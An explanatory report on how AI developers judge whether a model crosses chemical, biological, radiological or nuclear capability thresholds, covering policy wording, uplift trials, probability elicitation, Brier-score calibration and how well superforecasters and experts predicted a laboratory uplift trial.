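# Eliciting expert probabilities that an AI model crosses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability threshold

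## What a threshold determination is and why it rests on judgement

A threshold determination is an AI developer's formal decision on whether to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold, which is a written description of a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In June 2026, the US company Anthropic made this decision about its new model Claude Mythos 5 for CB-2, a threshold concerning novel chemical and biological weapons. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 but is "near the border" of it, and conceded that the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic did not attach a probability to this judgement.

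Such decisions recur with each major model. In September 2026 Anthropic placed the successor, Mythos 5.1, on the same side of the line, again with some uncertainty. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, no single test can show whether a model has crossed a given capability threshold, so somebody has to weigh incomplete evidence and state the probability that it has. That figure is the exceedance probability. The person who states it is the assessor, whether or not that person knows the science. For example, a policy lead who reads the test reports and writes down "30%" is an assessor. A specialist has first-hand working knowledge of the relevant science or weapons field, as a virologist does after ten years of handling dangerous pathogens.

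### The thresholds in force

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its safety policy to September 2023. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three companies define their CBRN thresholds by uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available tools. For example, if students with a search engine get four steps of a ten-step plan right and similar students with the model get seven, the uplift is three steps.

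The table gives the current thresholds in plain words. They come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026).

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do | Older or parallel name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | CBRN-3 |
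| Anthropic | CB-2 | Substitute for the scarce expertise that novel weapons need, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit a world-leading specialist | CBRN-4 (approximately) |
| OpenAI | Tier 2 | Give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats | High |
| OpenAI | Tier 3 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the engineering of a biological threat with no human intervention | Critical |
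| Google DeepMind | CBRN tracked capability level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None (new in April 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

Some documents from 2025 still use the older names. CBRN-3 closely matches CB-1, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. CBRN-4 matches CB-2 less closely. Anthropic added CBRN-4 in March 2025 to describe substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, whereas CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards, not a threshold. It includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and protection against theft of the model, and Anthropic still applies it to models at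 CB-1. OpenAI uses High and Critical in its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and uses the numbered tiers in a newer framework written to meet Californian and European rules.

A threshold determination depends heavily on the details of the threshold's definition. For CB-2, Anthropic considers weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and a pool of world-leading specialists numbering perhaps in the hundreds. It suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

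Threshold definitions also change. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, weeks before the Mythos 5 verdict. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party record of policy changes, the earlier wording centred on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic regards the new text as a clarification. The revision may have affected the verdict, because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, which sounds closer to the old description than to the new one.

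### What the evidence cannot settle

Automated tests, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks against an answer key or a rubric, are the cheapest evidence. OpenAI treats its own tests as proxies. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats any single round of capability elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

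Tests also become less useful as models improve. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts average 0.221, while the four recent models for which Anthropic reports scores lie between 0.47 and 0.57. All four more than double the expert score, so beating the experts no longer helps to decide which model is over a threshold. A more capable model can even score lower than a weaker one. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable, although its less capable predecessor had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped sub-steps the rubric rewards, not to a real loss of ability. A rule that applied the 0.80 cutoff mechanically would have flagged only the less capable model.

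Uplift trials come closer to what the thresholds describe, because they compare people who have the model with people who do not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest so far, which Amazon ran on a model before its release. About 530 people, most with some relevant coursework but no finished degree in the field, wrote attack plans for assigned scenarios. One group had only ordinary internet search, and another had the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second, which let the researchers separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. At least two technical and two operational specialists rated each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

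Gupta and colleagues called the uplift material only if some rating rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, in both the creating and the improving comparison. Only the radiological domain met that rule. On a secondary criterion the picture was quite different: the specialists judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% to 69% of plans, depending on the domain, and all four domains cleared the 10% bar that the researchers had settled on in discussion with specialists. So the same data put the model over the line in one domain or in four, depending on which criterion one reads, and people chose the criteria. (Their overall rule required a model to exceed every criterion at once.)

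Most trials are far smaller. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some with the internet alone. Gupta and colleagues recount that the trial, which used models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference. With so few teams, only a very large effect could have been statistically significant. Anthropic's chemical trial for Mythos 5 compared seven chemists who had the model with three who did not. The participants in such trials are also stand-ins for the determined groups that the thresholds concern. They write plans over hours or days, under supervision, whereas those groups would have to buy materials, fail, and try again.

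In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous help and rate what they get. They can follow leads that no test designer foresaw, and a single alarming session proves that the model can give such help. But it does not show how often a less skilled user would get the same help, which is Gupta and colleagues' main reservation about the method. The chemists who probed Mythos 5 got more out of it the more expertise they had, which gives this concern some support. A specialist's session may therefore overstate what a novice could extract, and novices are the users who matter for CB-1 or Tier 2.

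No one builds the weapon to see whether the plan works. Anthropic acknowledges that, before launch, it could not directly test whether the model's biological designs would work. Gupta and colleagues describe their specialists' estimates of success as projections and argue that researchers must never permit a real-world attempt. An uplift trial therefore ends in an expert opinion about a document. That is much better than nothing, but it still depends on judgement, now the rater's instead of the developer's.

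Public evidence is also uneven across the four domains. Every automated CBRN test in the Mythos 5 system card is biological; the chemical evidence comes from red teaming and the trial with ten chemists. Anthropic's present thresholds leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google's levels cover CBRN as a whole. An early version of OpenAI's framework tracked all four domains, but the version announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* treats nuclear and radiological risks as a research area. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified, that physical obstacles such as access to fissile material are large, and that no one can fully study the question outside a classified setting.

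The Amazon result fits poorly with this, because the study found material uplift in a domain that two of the three developers leave outside their thresholds. However, one study of written plans is weak support for any general claim, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria after Amazon added safeguards. The study's nuclear scenario involved smuggling material across a border, not making a weapon, so its negative result is little evidence about nuclear weapons development.

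### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic the determination for a new model goes through these steps, as Anthropic sets them out:

1. Staff test several snapshots of the model from different points in training, and gather the findings of outside red teams and evaluators.
2. The company's own subject-matter experts write up the results and their analysis.
3. Colleagues inside the company comment on the draft.
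4. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, receives the papers and makes the final determination.

A wider Risk Report, covering all the company's released models, follows every three to six months. For that report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve the report explicitly. Outside review is compulsory only for a heavily redacted report on a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing CB-2 does not make outside review compulsory, though the trust can ask for one at any time.

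OpenAI first checks whether a model's test scores reach levels it set in advance as signs that the model may have reached a new tier. It then considers red teaming, expert consultation and outside evaluations, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and under the April 2025 edition of the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. In August 2026 OpenAI described a case involving a cyber threshold rather than a CBRN one. It had concluded the night before, from test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as if it has, a policy known as the rule-out standard.

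Google sets "alert thresholds" some distance below the critical level. When a model reaches one, internal and external experts assess how close it is to that level, and an "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google does not say who makes up that function, and it admits that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

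None of the three companies requires the person who signs off to be a specialist. A Responsible Scaling Officer may know the test programme in detail but still be unable to tell whether a virologist's alarm about a particular protocol is justified.

### What a probability means for a single model

Mythos 5 either can or cannot do what CB-2 describes, at least if the description is clear enough for there to be a right answer. There is only one Mythos 5, and whether it has the capability is not random, so an exceedance probability of 20% cannot mean that the model exceeds the threshold one time in five.

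Whether a model crosses the threshold is a one-off fact, so on the usual reading a probability for it is a degree of belief based on the assessor's information. In betting terms, an assessor who states 20% should be indifferent between $20 and a ticket that pays $100 if the model is over the threshold. Two assessors with different evidence can state different figures for the same model without either having reasoned badly. An assessor's figure should also change when new trial results arrive, even though the model has not changed.

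Degrees of belief can still be checked if the assessor states many of them. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an assessor gives a probability of 20% to each of fifty claims, about ten should turn out true. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate claims that turn out true from those that do not. It is high for an assessor who gives 90% to most of the true claims and 5% to most of the false ones.

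An assessor can have perfect calibration and no resolution. Suppose six of twenty models are over a threshold. An assessor who gives all twenty a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated, but these estimates are useless for deciding which models need safeguards. A second assessor gives 50% to ten models, five of which are over the threshold, and 10% to the other ten, one of which is over. This assessor is equally well calibrated, and the estimates are far more helpful for deciding where safeguards are needed.

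The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, captures the difference. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The first assessor scores 0.21 and the second 0.17. The score splits exactly into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Base uncertainty depends only on the overall share of models over the line, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both assessors. Both also have a calibration error of zero. In each of the second assessor's groups, the share of models over the line differs from the overall 30% by 20 percentage points. This gives a resolution of 0.2² = 0.04, which accounts for the whole gap between the two assessors' scores.

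This arithmetic can only be done if someone eventually learns the outcome. For CBRN thresholds that almost never happens, because nobody runs the decisive experiment and the absence of an attack proves little about what a model could have done. A developer therefore has almost no past exceedance probabilities that can be checked against outcomes, so evidence of an assessor's calibration has to come from other questions whose answers become known.

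## Wording the question so that a probability can be attached to it

A probability can only be attached to a claim that is either true or false. "Mythos 5 crosses CB-2" is too ambiguous for this, because two people who know everything the model can do could still disagree about it if one reads "functionally substitute" more strictly than the other. An assessor who puts a probability on that sentence is unsure about both what the model can do and what the words mean. Tests and trials reduce only the uncertainty about capability, so somebody has to choose a reading to remove the uncertainty about meaning.

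### The clarity test

Decision analysts check wording with the clarity test, which they usually credit to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. The questioner imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including how any experiment would come out, but makes no judgement calls. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking what the questioner meant. "Will Paris be hot tomorrow?" fails, but it can be reworded as "Will the thermometer at Orly airport read 30°C or more at noon tomorrow?", which passes. No real person has to be able to find the answer, so a CBRN threshold can pass even though nobody will ever run the decisive experiment, as long as it is clear what that experiment would have to show.

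CB-2 does not pass, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attaches four explanatory footnotes to its two sentences.

| Words in CB-2 | What the clairvoyant would have to ask |
|---|---|
| "functionally substitute" | For everything the specialist contributes, or only for the advice without which the project would stall? |
| "currently the primary barrier" | What if materials turn out to be a bigger barrier than expertise? |
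| "a well-resourced team" | Anthropic's example has "millions of dollars". Is that two million or fifty? |
| "could, using the model" | In one attempt out of a hundred, or in most? Within what time? With the safeguards on or off? |
| "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | Which stages count, given that Anthropic lists them only "as relevant"? |
| "would otherwise require" | Would all such teams have needed a specialist, or most of them? |
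| "one of a small number" | Anthropic suggests hundreds. Does the 1,500th most capable person count? |
| "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | In deaths, in economic damage, or in either? |

These gaps matter for Mythos 5 because Anthropic places it near the threshold. Most of them would be harmless if the model were far from it.

The word "could" is probably the biggest problem in CB-2's wording, because it doesn't specify how likely success must be. Suppose that a team of the right kind would succeed 30% of the time with a world-leading specialist and 2% of the time without one, and that the model raises the 2% to 15%. CB-2 gives no way to decide whether that model is a substitute for the specialist. This omission is common. Gupta and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of five AI companies and found that only Amazon's explicitly required that a CBRN weapon could be produced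 *reliably*.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later Mythos 5.1 verdict, describes CB-2 in two ways that amount to different questions. It opens by describing CB-2 as replacing extremely specialised expertise, but a later note says the assessment is about whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers". Anthropic already thinks that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams, so on the "accelerate" reading the answer for that model would be close to yes.

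Anthropic's summaries also differ from its policy. In the policy, CB-1 concerns significantly helping people to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. The system card for Mythos 5.1 shortens this to "meaningfully help" someone "synthesize a known weapon". This leaves out deployment, so an assessor who had read only the summary would be estimating the probability of crossing a lower threshold than the one in the policy.

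### One figure, two uncertainties

Suppose an assessor sees three plausible readings of CB-2. On the strict reading, the team must succeed about as often with the model as it would with the specialist. On the middle reading, the model only has to supply the specialist's advice at the stage where the team would have stalled. On the loose reading, meaningful acceleration is enough. The assessor estimates the probability that each reading is the intended one, which serves as its weight, and then the probability that the model crosses the threshold under that reading. The numbers are illustrative.

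| Reading | Weight | Exceedance probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Loose | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.33 |

If the assessor reports only "33%", the person deciding will probably take it as moderate doubt about the model and order more tests. But the assessor's probability is 10%, 40% or 80%, depending on how the threshold is read. Almost half of the 33% comes from the loose reading, which the assessor thinks is the least likely to be the intended one. A short conversation with whoever wrote the threshold would establish which of the three probabilities applies, without any new tests.

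Ambiguous wording does more damage when several people answer. A colleague who agrees with every exceedance probability in the table, but gives the strict reading a weight of 0.2 and the loose one 0.5, arrives at 54%. The two assessors appear to disagree about the model, although their answers differ only because they interpret the question differently. Ambiguity can also hide a real disagreement. Someone who assumes the strict reading and answers 33% seems to agree with the first assessor, but thinks the model is more than three times as likely to meet the strict standard.

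The Brier score can show how much ambiguous wording adds to the expected error. If the assessor's beliefs are well calibrated, the expected score for a single forecast of 33% is 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22. If someone settles the reading first, the expected score is the weighted average of 0.10 × 0.90, 0.40 × 0.60 and 0.80 × 0.20, which is about 0.15. So about a third of the expected error in this example comes from the wording.

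When a threshold can be read in more than one way, assessors should report the probability that the model crosses it under each reading. If the intended reading is still unclear, they should also report the weight given to each one. Virologists are poorly placed to supply these weights, because experience with dangerous pathogens doesn't tell them what the developer's policy team meant. The developer can say which reading it intends.

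There is a case for leaving thresholds somewhat loose. When Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to prespecified tests in October 2024, it argued that such tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative, and that its most accurate tests change often. Its experience with the threshold for automated AI research also supports leaving thresholds loose. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic conceded in April that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and chose the pace of progress. It revised the definition again in July, admitting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

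This is a reasonable argument about which rule should bind a company, but a much weaker one about what to ask an assessor, because a developer can ask three precise questions without committing itself to any of them. If all three answers are 5%, the vagueness did not matter, but if they are 10%, 40% and 80%, the developer knows it has to choose between the questions.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with exceedance

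An exceedance probability is the probability that a model's capabilities exceed the threshold. People often confuse it with the probability that the developer will announce a crossing, that a trial will show a given amount of uplift, or that harm will follow. These four probabilities can differ widely for the same model.

Forecasters like questions about announcements because anyone can check the answer. In June 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus opened one question on when Anthropic will first report a model at or above CBRN risk level 4, and another on when Google will first report one at or above CBRN uplift level 1. The estimate was 16 October 2027 for Anthropic and later than June 2036 for Google. Only three people had answered the first question and one had answered the second, so the dates mean very little.

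Even with thousands of forecasters, the answers to these questions would depend on company behaviour as well as capability. Suppose a model has a 33% probability of being over the threshold. One developer follows the rule-out standard and announces a crossing in 95% of cases where the model is over the threshold and 50% of cases where it is not. The probability of an announcement is then 0.33 × 0.95 + 0.67 × 0.50, or about 65%. Another developer waits for firm proof and announces a crossing in 40% of cases where the model is over the threshold and 2% of cases where it is not, which makes the probability of an announcement about 15%.

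The Anthropic question also relies on the term "CBRN level 4", which Anthropic's policy no longer uses. The nearest equivalent, CB-2, differs in substance, so if Anthropic announced that a model had crossed CB-2, forecasters would first have to settle whether that counted as CBRN level 4.

A claim about a trial result is easier to pin down if it names what the trial measures. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task. The results are compatible, since people can write a good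 protocol and still fail to carry it out, but the prediction "a trial will show uplift" would have been true of the first study and false of the second.

Trials also report uplift in different units, which makes the question harder to word. In their survey of earlier trials, Gupta and colleagues list one in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI help, and a 2025 Anthropic trial, with eight to ten people per group, that found a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. A question about "at least twofold uplift" has to specify which measure must at least double, and whether that applies to the observed ratio or the true one.

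Harm is even less closely tied to whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it also depends on whether anyone attempts an attack, gets past the safeguards, and obtains the materials. A model can therefore be well over a threshold for years without an attack.

### Defining exceedance with a preset margin

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues replaces "significantly help" with a number. It defines exceedance as a gap in plan quality between people with the model and people with public tools, and the researchers fixed the size of the gap that counts in advance. The procedure had these steps:

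1. The researchers vetted over 2,000 registrants and accepted only people whose training lay between a minimum and a maximum for the domain. In chemistry and biology the minimum was one completed college course.
2. Participants had six hours to write a plan for an assigned scenario with a fixed budget. Those in the group that returned had another four hours on the second day to revise their plans with the model.
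3. A panel of 67 specialists graded each stage of the plans. Technical specialists rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and both technical and operational specialists estimated chances of success from 0 to 100%. An additional specialist stepped in when two ratings were at least three points or 30 percentage points apart.
4. To measure help in creating plans, the researchers compared plans written with the model against all the first-day plans written without it. To measure help in improving plans, they compared the returning group's revised plans with the same people's originals.
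5. The researchers applied their rule for material uplift to each measure separately, so one measure that rose by a tenth of its range (one point or ten percentage points) in both comparisons was enough. They tested significance at the 5% level, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

The researchers also checked whether plans made with the model were reliable enough to worry about. They averaged the specialists' estimates of success for these plans and compared the averages with thresholds taken from past plots and thefts. The table shows the results, with the thresholds in brackets. In the nuclear scenario, "delivery" means smuggling material, so there is no casualty estimate.

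| Domain | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 8% (17%) | n/a |

The clearest radiological gains were in the technical quality of plans that people created from scratch. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but not the science. In at least one domain, the results for creating plans and for improving them moved significantly in opposite directions, so a trial that tested only one could have been misleading.

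This is much better than "significantly help" because a clairvoyant could say whether the observed gap reached a tenth of the scale. But several judgements remain, some of which determine the result.

The choice of margin affects which increases count. A rise in the estimated chance of success from 5% to 14% nearly triples it but falls short of a ten-point margin, while a rise from 60% to 70% meets it. For catastrophic weapons, the first increase is arguably more worrying, and it would have met a margin set as a ratio.

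The bars for reliability are based on few historical cases. The 7% bar for radiological delivery comes from 3 of 42 known plots, and the 26% bar for biological delivery comes from 23 of 89. The radiological result of 23% would have fallen short of the biological bar. The researchers had no biological or radiological attack with 100 or more casualties to count, so they used smaller attacks to set an upper bound for mass casualties.

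The result also depends on how the plans are graded. For biological plans made with the model, technical specialists put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and operational specialists put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is below the 4% bar, whereas the average of the two, 11.1%, would have been well above it. They also told technical graders not to penalise brief plans if the graders were fairly sure that the writer could have supplied more detail given time. This is sensible, but it makes each grade partly a guess about what the writer knew.

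The rule also doesn't give a probability. It tests whether the true gap is above zero and whether the *observed* gap reaches the margin, but not whether the true gap reaches the margin. Suppose a trial finds a gap of 12 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3 points. The result is highly significant and above the 10-point margin, so the verdict is yes. If the assessor has no other information and the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the true gap is at least 10 points is about 75%. With an observed gap of 9 points and the same standard error, the verdict is no, but the probability is still about 37%. Publishing these probabilities would tell readers much more than a yes or no verdict.

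Even the 75% would be about written plans by people with a little coursework and, in three of the four domains, an imaginary budget of $7,500. That is informative about CB-1 but almost uninformative about CB-2, where the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs.

### When the threshold's wording changes

Anthropic used two definitions of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, applied the threshold to models able to "significantly help threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons whose potential damage was "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since 26 May, the model has had to substitute for scarce expertise, but potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". The July edition of the policy lists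 no further change to CB-2.

The May revision made the threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing anyone might have counted in March but not in June. A model that replaces a specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 might count only under the new wording. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the new wording as narrower. He finds it reasonable to focus on scarce expertise as the main scenario, but worries about considering only that scenario.

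This does not mean that Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold. Anthropic said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that statement does not mention the damage far beyond COVID-19 that the threshold specified.

Changes like this spoil comparisons over time. Suppose one assessor judges a spring model and a summer model under both wordings:

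| | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| Spring model | 10% | 6% |
| Summer model | 40% | 20% |

If the developer publishes each figure under the wording current at the time, readers see a rise from 10% to 20%, even though the probability more than tripled under fixed wording. This takes little work to fix. Whenever a threshold changes, the developer should have the same assessors judge the latest model under both the old and new wording, and publish both figures.

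Forecasts about announcements can also go wrong if the company rewords the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, someone forecasting an announcement has to predict changes to the policy as well as the next model. Someone assessing capability can avoid this by including the threshold's text and version number in the question.

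### A checklist for the question

CSIS recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome, the actor, what the actor already has, and the constraints that remain. A question that asks for a probability needs a little more:

- **Model version.** Name the exact snapshot and the tools it can use, since developers test several snapshots during training.
- **Safeguards on or off.** Amazon's model exceeded the criteria before mitigation and not afterwards.
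- **Actor.** Give the number of people and their training, and state whom they cannot recruit.
- **Resources.** Give a budget, a time limit and the equipment available.
- **Comparison tools.** Say what the actor would use instead. The best models of 2023 and a search engine are different baselines.
- **Date.** Fix the date of the evidence and the version of the threshold text.

The question also needs to state a success rate. For CB-2, one possible wording is: "Suppose that fewer than one in twenty ten-person teams with recent PhDs, $5 million and no world-leading specialist would complete every stage within two years using the best models of 2023. Would at least a quarter of such teams do so using the released version of Mythos 5, with safeguards off and the tools available on 1 July 2026?" The developer would still have to define the stages and the severity of the weapon in a restricted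 annex. Assessors could dispute every number in this wording, but they can now do so before they state a probability.

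## Choosing whom to ask: how accurate specialists and non-specialists have been

Specialists are the obvious people to ask, because a non-specialist may be unable to tell a real bottleneck from a minor one. Suppose test reports show that a model gives good help with nine of the ten stages of a biological project. Unlike most policy leads, a virologist can judge whether the tenth stage is routine work or the one at which most projects fail. The right exceedance probability might be 60% in the first case and 5% in the second.

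Assessors who can't follow the science are also likely to rely on benchmark scores, because reading a score takes no expertise. In biology, these scores have far exceeded what people achieve using the models. Recent models score more than twice as high as experts on virology questions written by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices using a model scored only 28% on these questions, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap may be because the novices had older models, and some because novices fail to get as much out of a model as they could.

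Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI help. With that help, they beat experts who had only the internet on several benchmarks. All the tasks were done at a computer, and an assessor who has never worked in a laboratory may not see why that matters.

Non-specialists may also not realise that they have missed errors. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past bioweapons programmes at George Mason University, told the Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The same applies to a non-specialist assessor reading a transcript. Anthropic found that PhD-level experts wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments with its models than with the internet alone, yet every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment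 fail. A lay reader would probably have missed these errors and noticed only that the protocols were long and confidently written.

### What ignorance costs and what overconfidence costs

These are good reasons to expect a non-specialist's probabilities to be less informative, but weaker reasons to expect them to be poorly calibrated, since people who know they can't tell one model from another can give the same cautious figure for all of them. The Brier score separates the two failings. Suppose three of ten models have crossed the threshold, and three assessors judge all ten.

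| Assessor | Probabilities stated | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious non-specialist | 0.3 for every model | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Specialist | 0.9 for the three over the line, 0.1 for the rest | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Overconfident non-specialist | 0.9 for five (two are over), 0.1 for five (one is over) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The cautious assessor scores 0.21, the same as anyone who gives every model the overall share of 30%. The specialist is off by 0.1 every time and scores 0.1² = 0.01. The overconfident assessor is off by 0.9 on four models (three false alarms and one miss) and by 0.1 on six, which gives (4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.33.

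The overconfident assessor knows something, because 40% of the models they rated high cross the threshold, compared with 20% of those they rated low. If they had stated 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, they would have scored 0.20, slightly better than the cautious assessor. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 0.13 of the gap between their score and the specialist's, and lack of knowledge accounts for the other 0.19.

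Ignorance reduces resolution, while unwarranted confidence worsens calibration. To be well calibrated, the cautious assessor still needs to know that about 30% of the models are over the threshold. Someone who gave 0.5 for every model would have a Brier score of 0.25. Nobody knows this share for CBRN thresholds, so even a cautious assessor may be somewhat miscalibrated.

A developer deciding about a particular model needs people who can distinguish models that cross the threshold from models that don't (resolution), which is the reason to ask specialists. It also needs to know whether those specialists are overconfident, and it can't learn that from their credentials.

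### A laboratory trial and the people who tried to predict it

The best direct evidence on who judges such questions well comes from a trial and a survey that asked people to predict its result. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and CSIS cites it alongside the study of written protocols. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial worked.

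The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to language models. Their tasks modelled the reconstruction of a virus, using a benign one. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

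Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.759). The models may still have helped. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and people with models tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

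Before the trial's results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives each group's median forecast of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks, along with the rates that the trial's planners assumed when they chose the sample size.

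| | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the actual figures, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. But even the superforecasters' median for people with models was three times the actual figure. All three groups erred in the same direction, so no way of averaging their medians would have produced the right answer.

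None of the differences between groups is significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing virologists with everyone else, Parry and colleagues report p = 0.065 on the question about people with models and p = 0.179 on the internet-only question. Comparing superforecasters with both kinds of expert together, they report p = 0.239 and p = 0.727, respectively. (These are t-tests, which compare averages, so they can give high p-values even when the medians are far apart.) They also ran a bootstrap, redrawing the sample of respondents at random many times to see how often a result recurs. The order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the redraws. Parry and colleagues call the ordering robust for this reason, which seems generous, although they also decline to draw definitive conclusions from a single noisy result.

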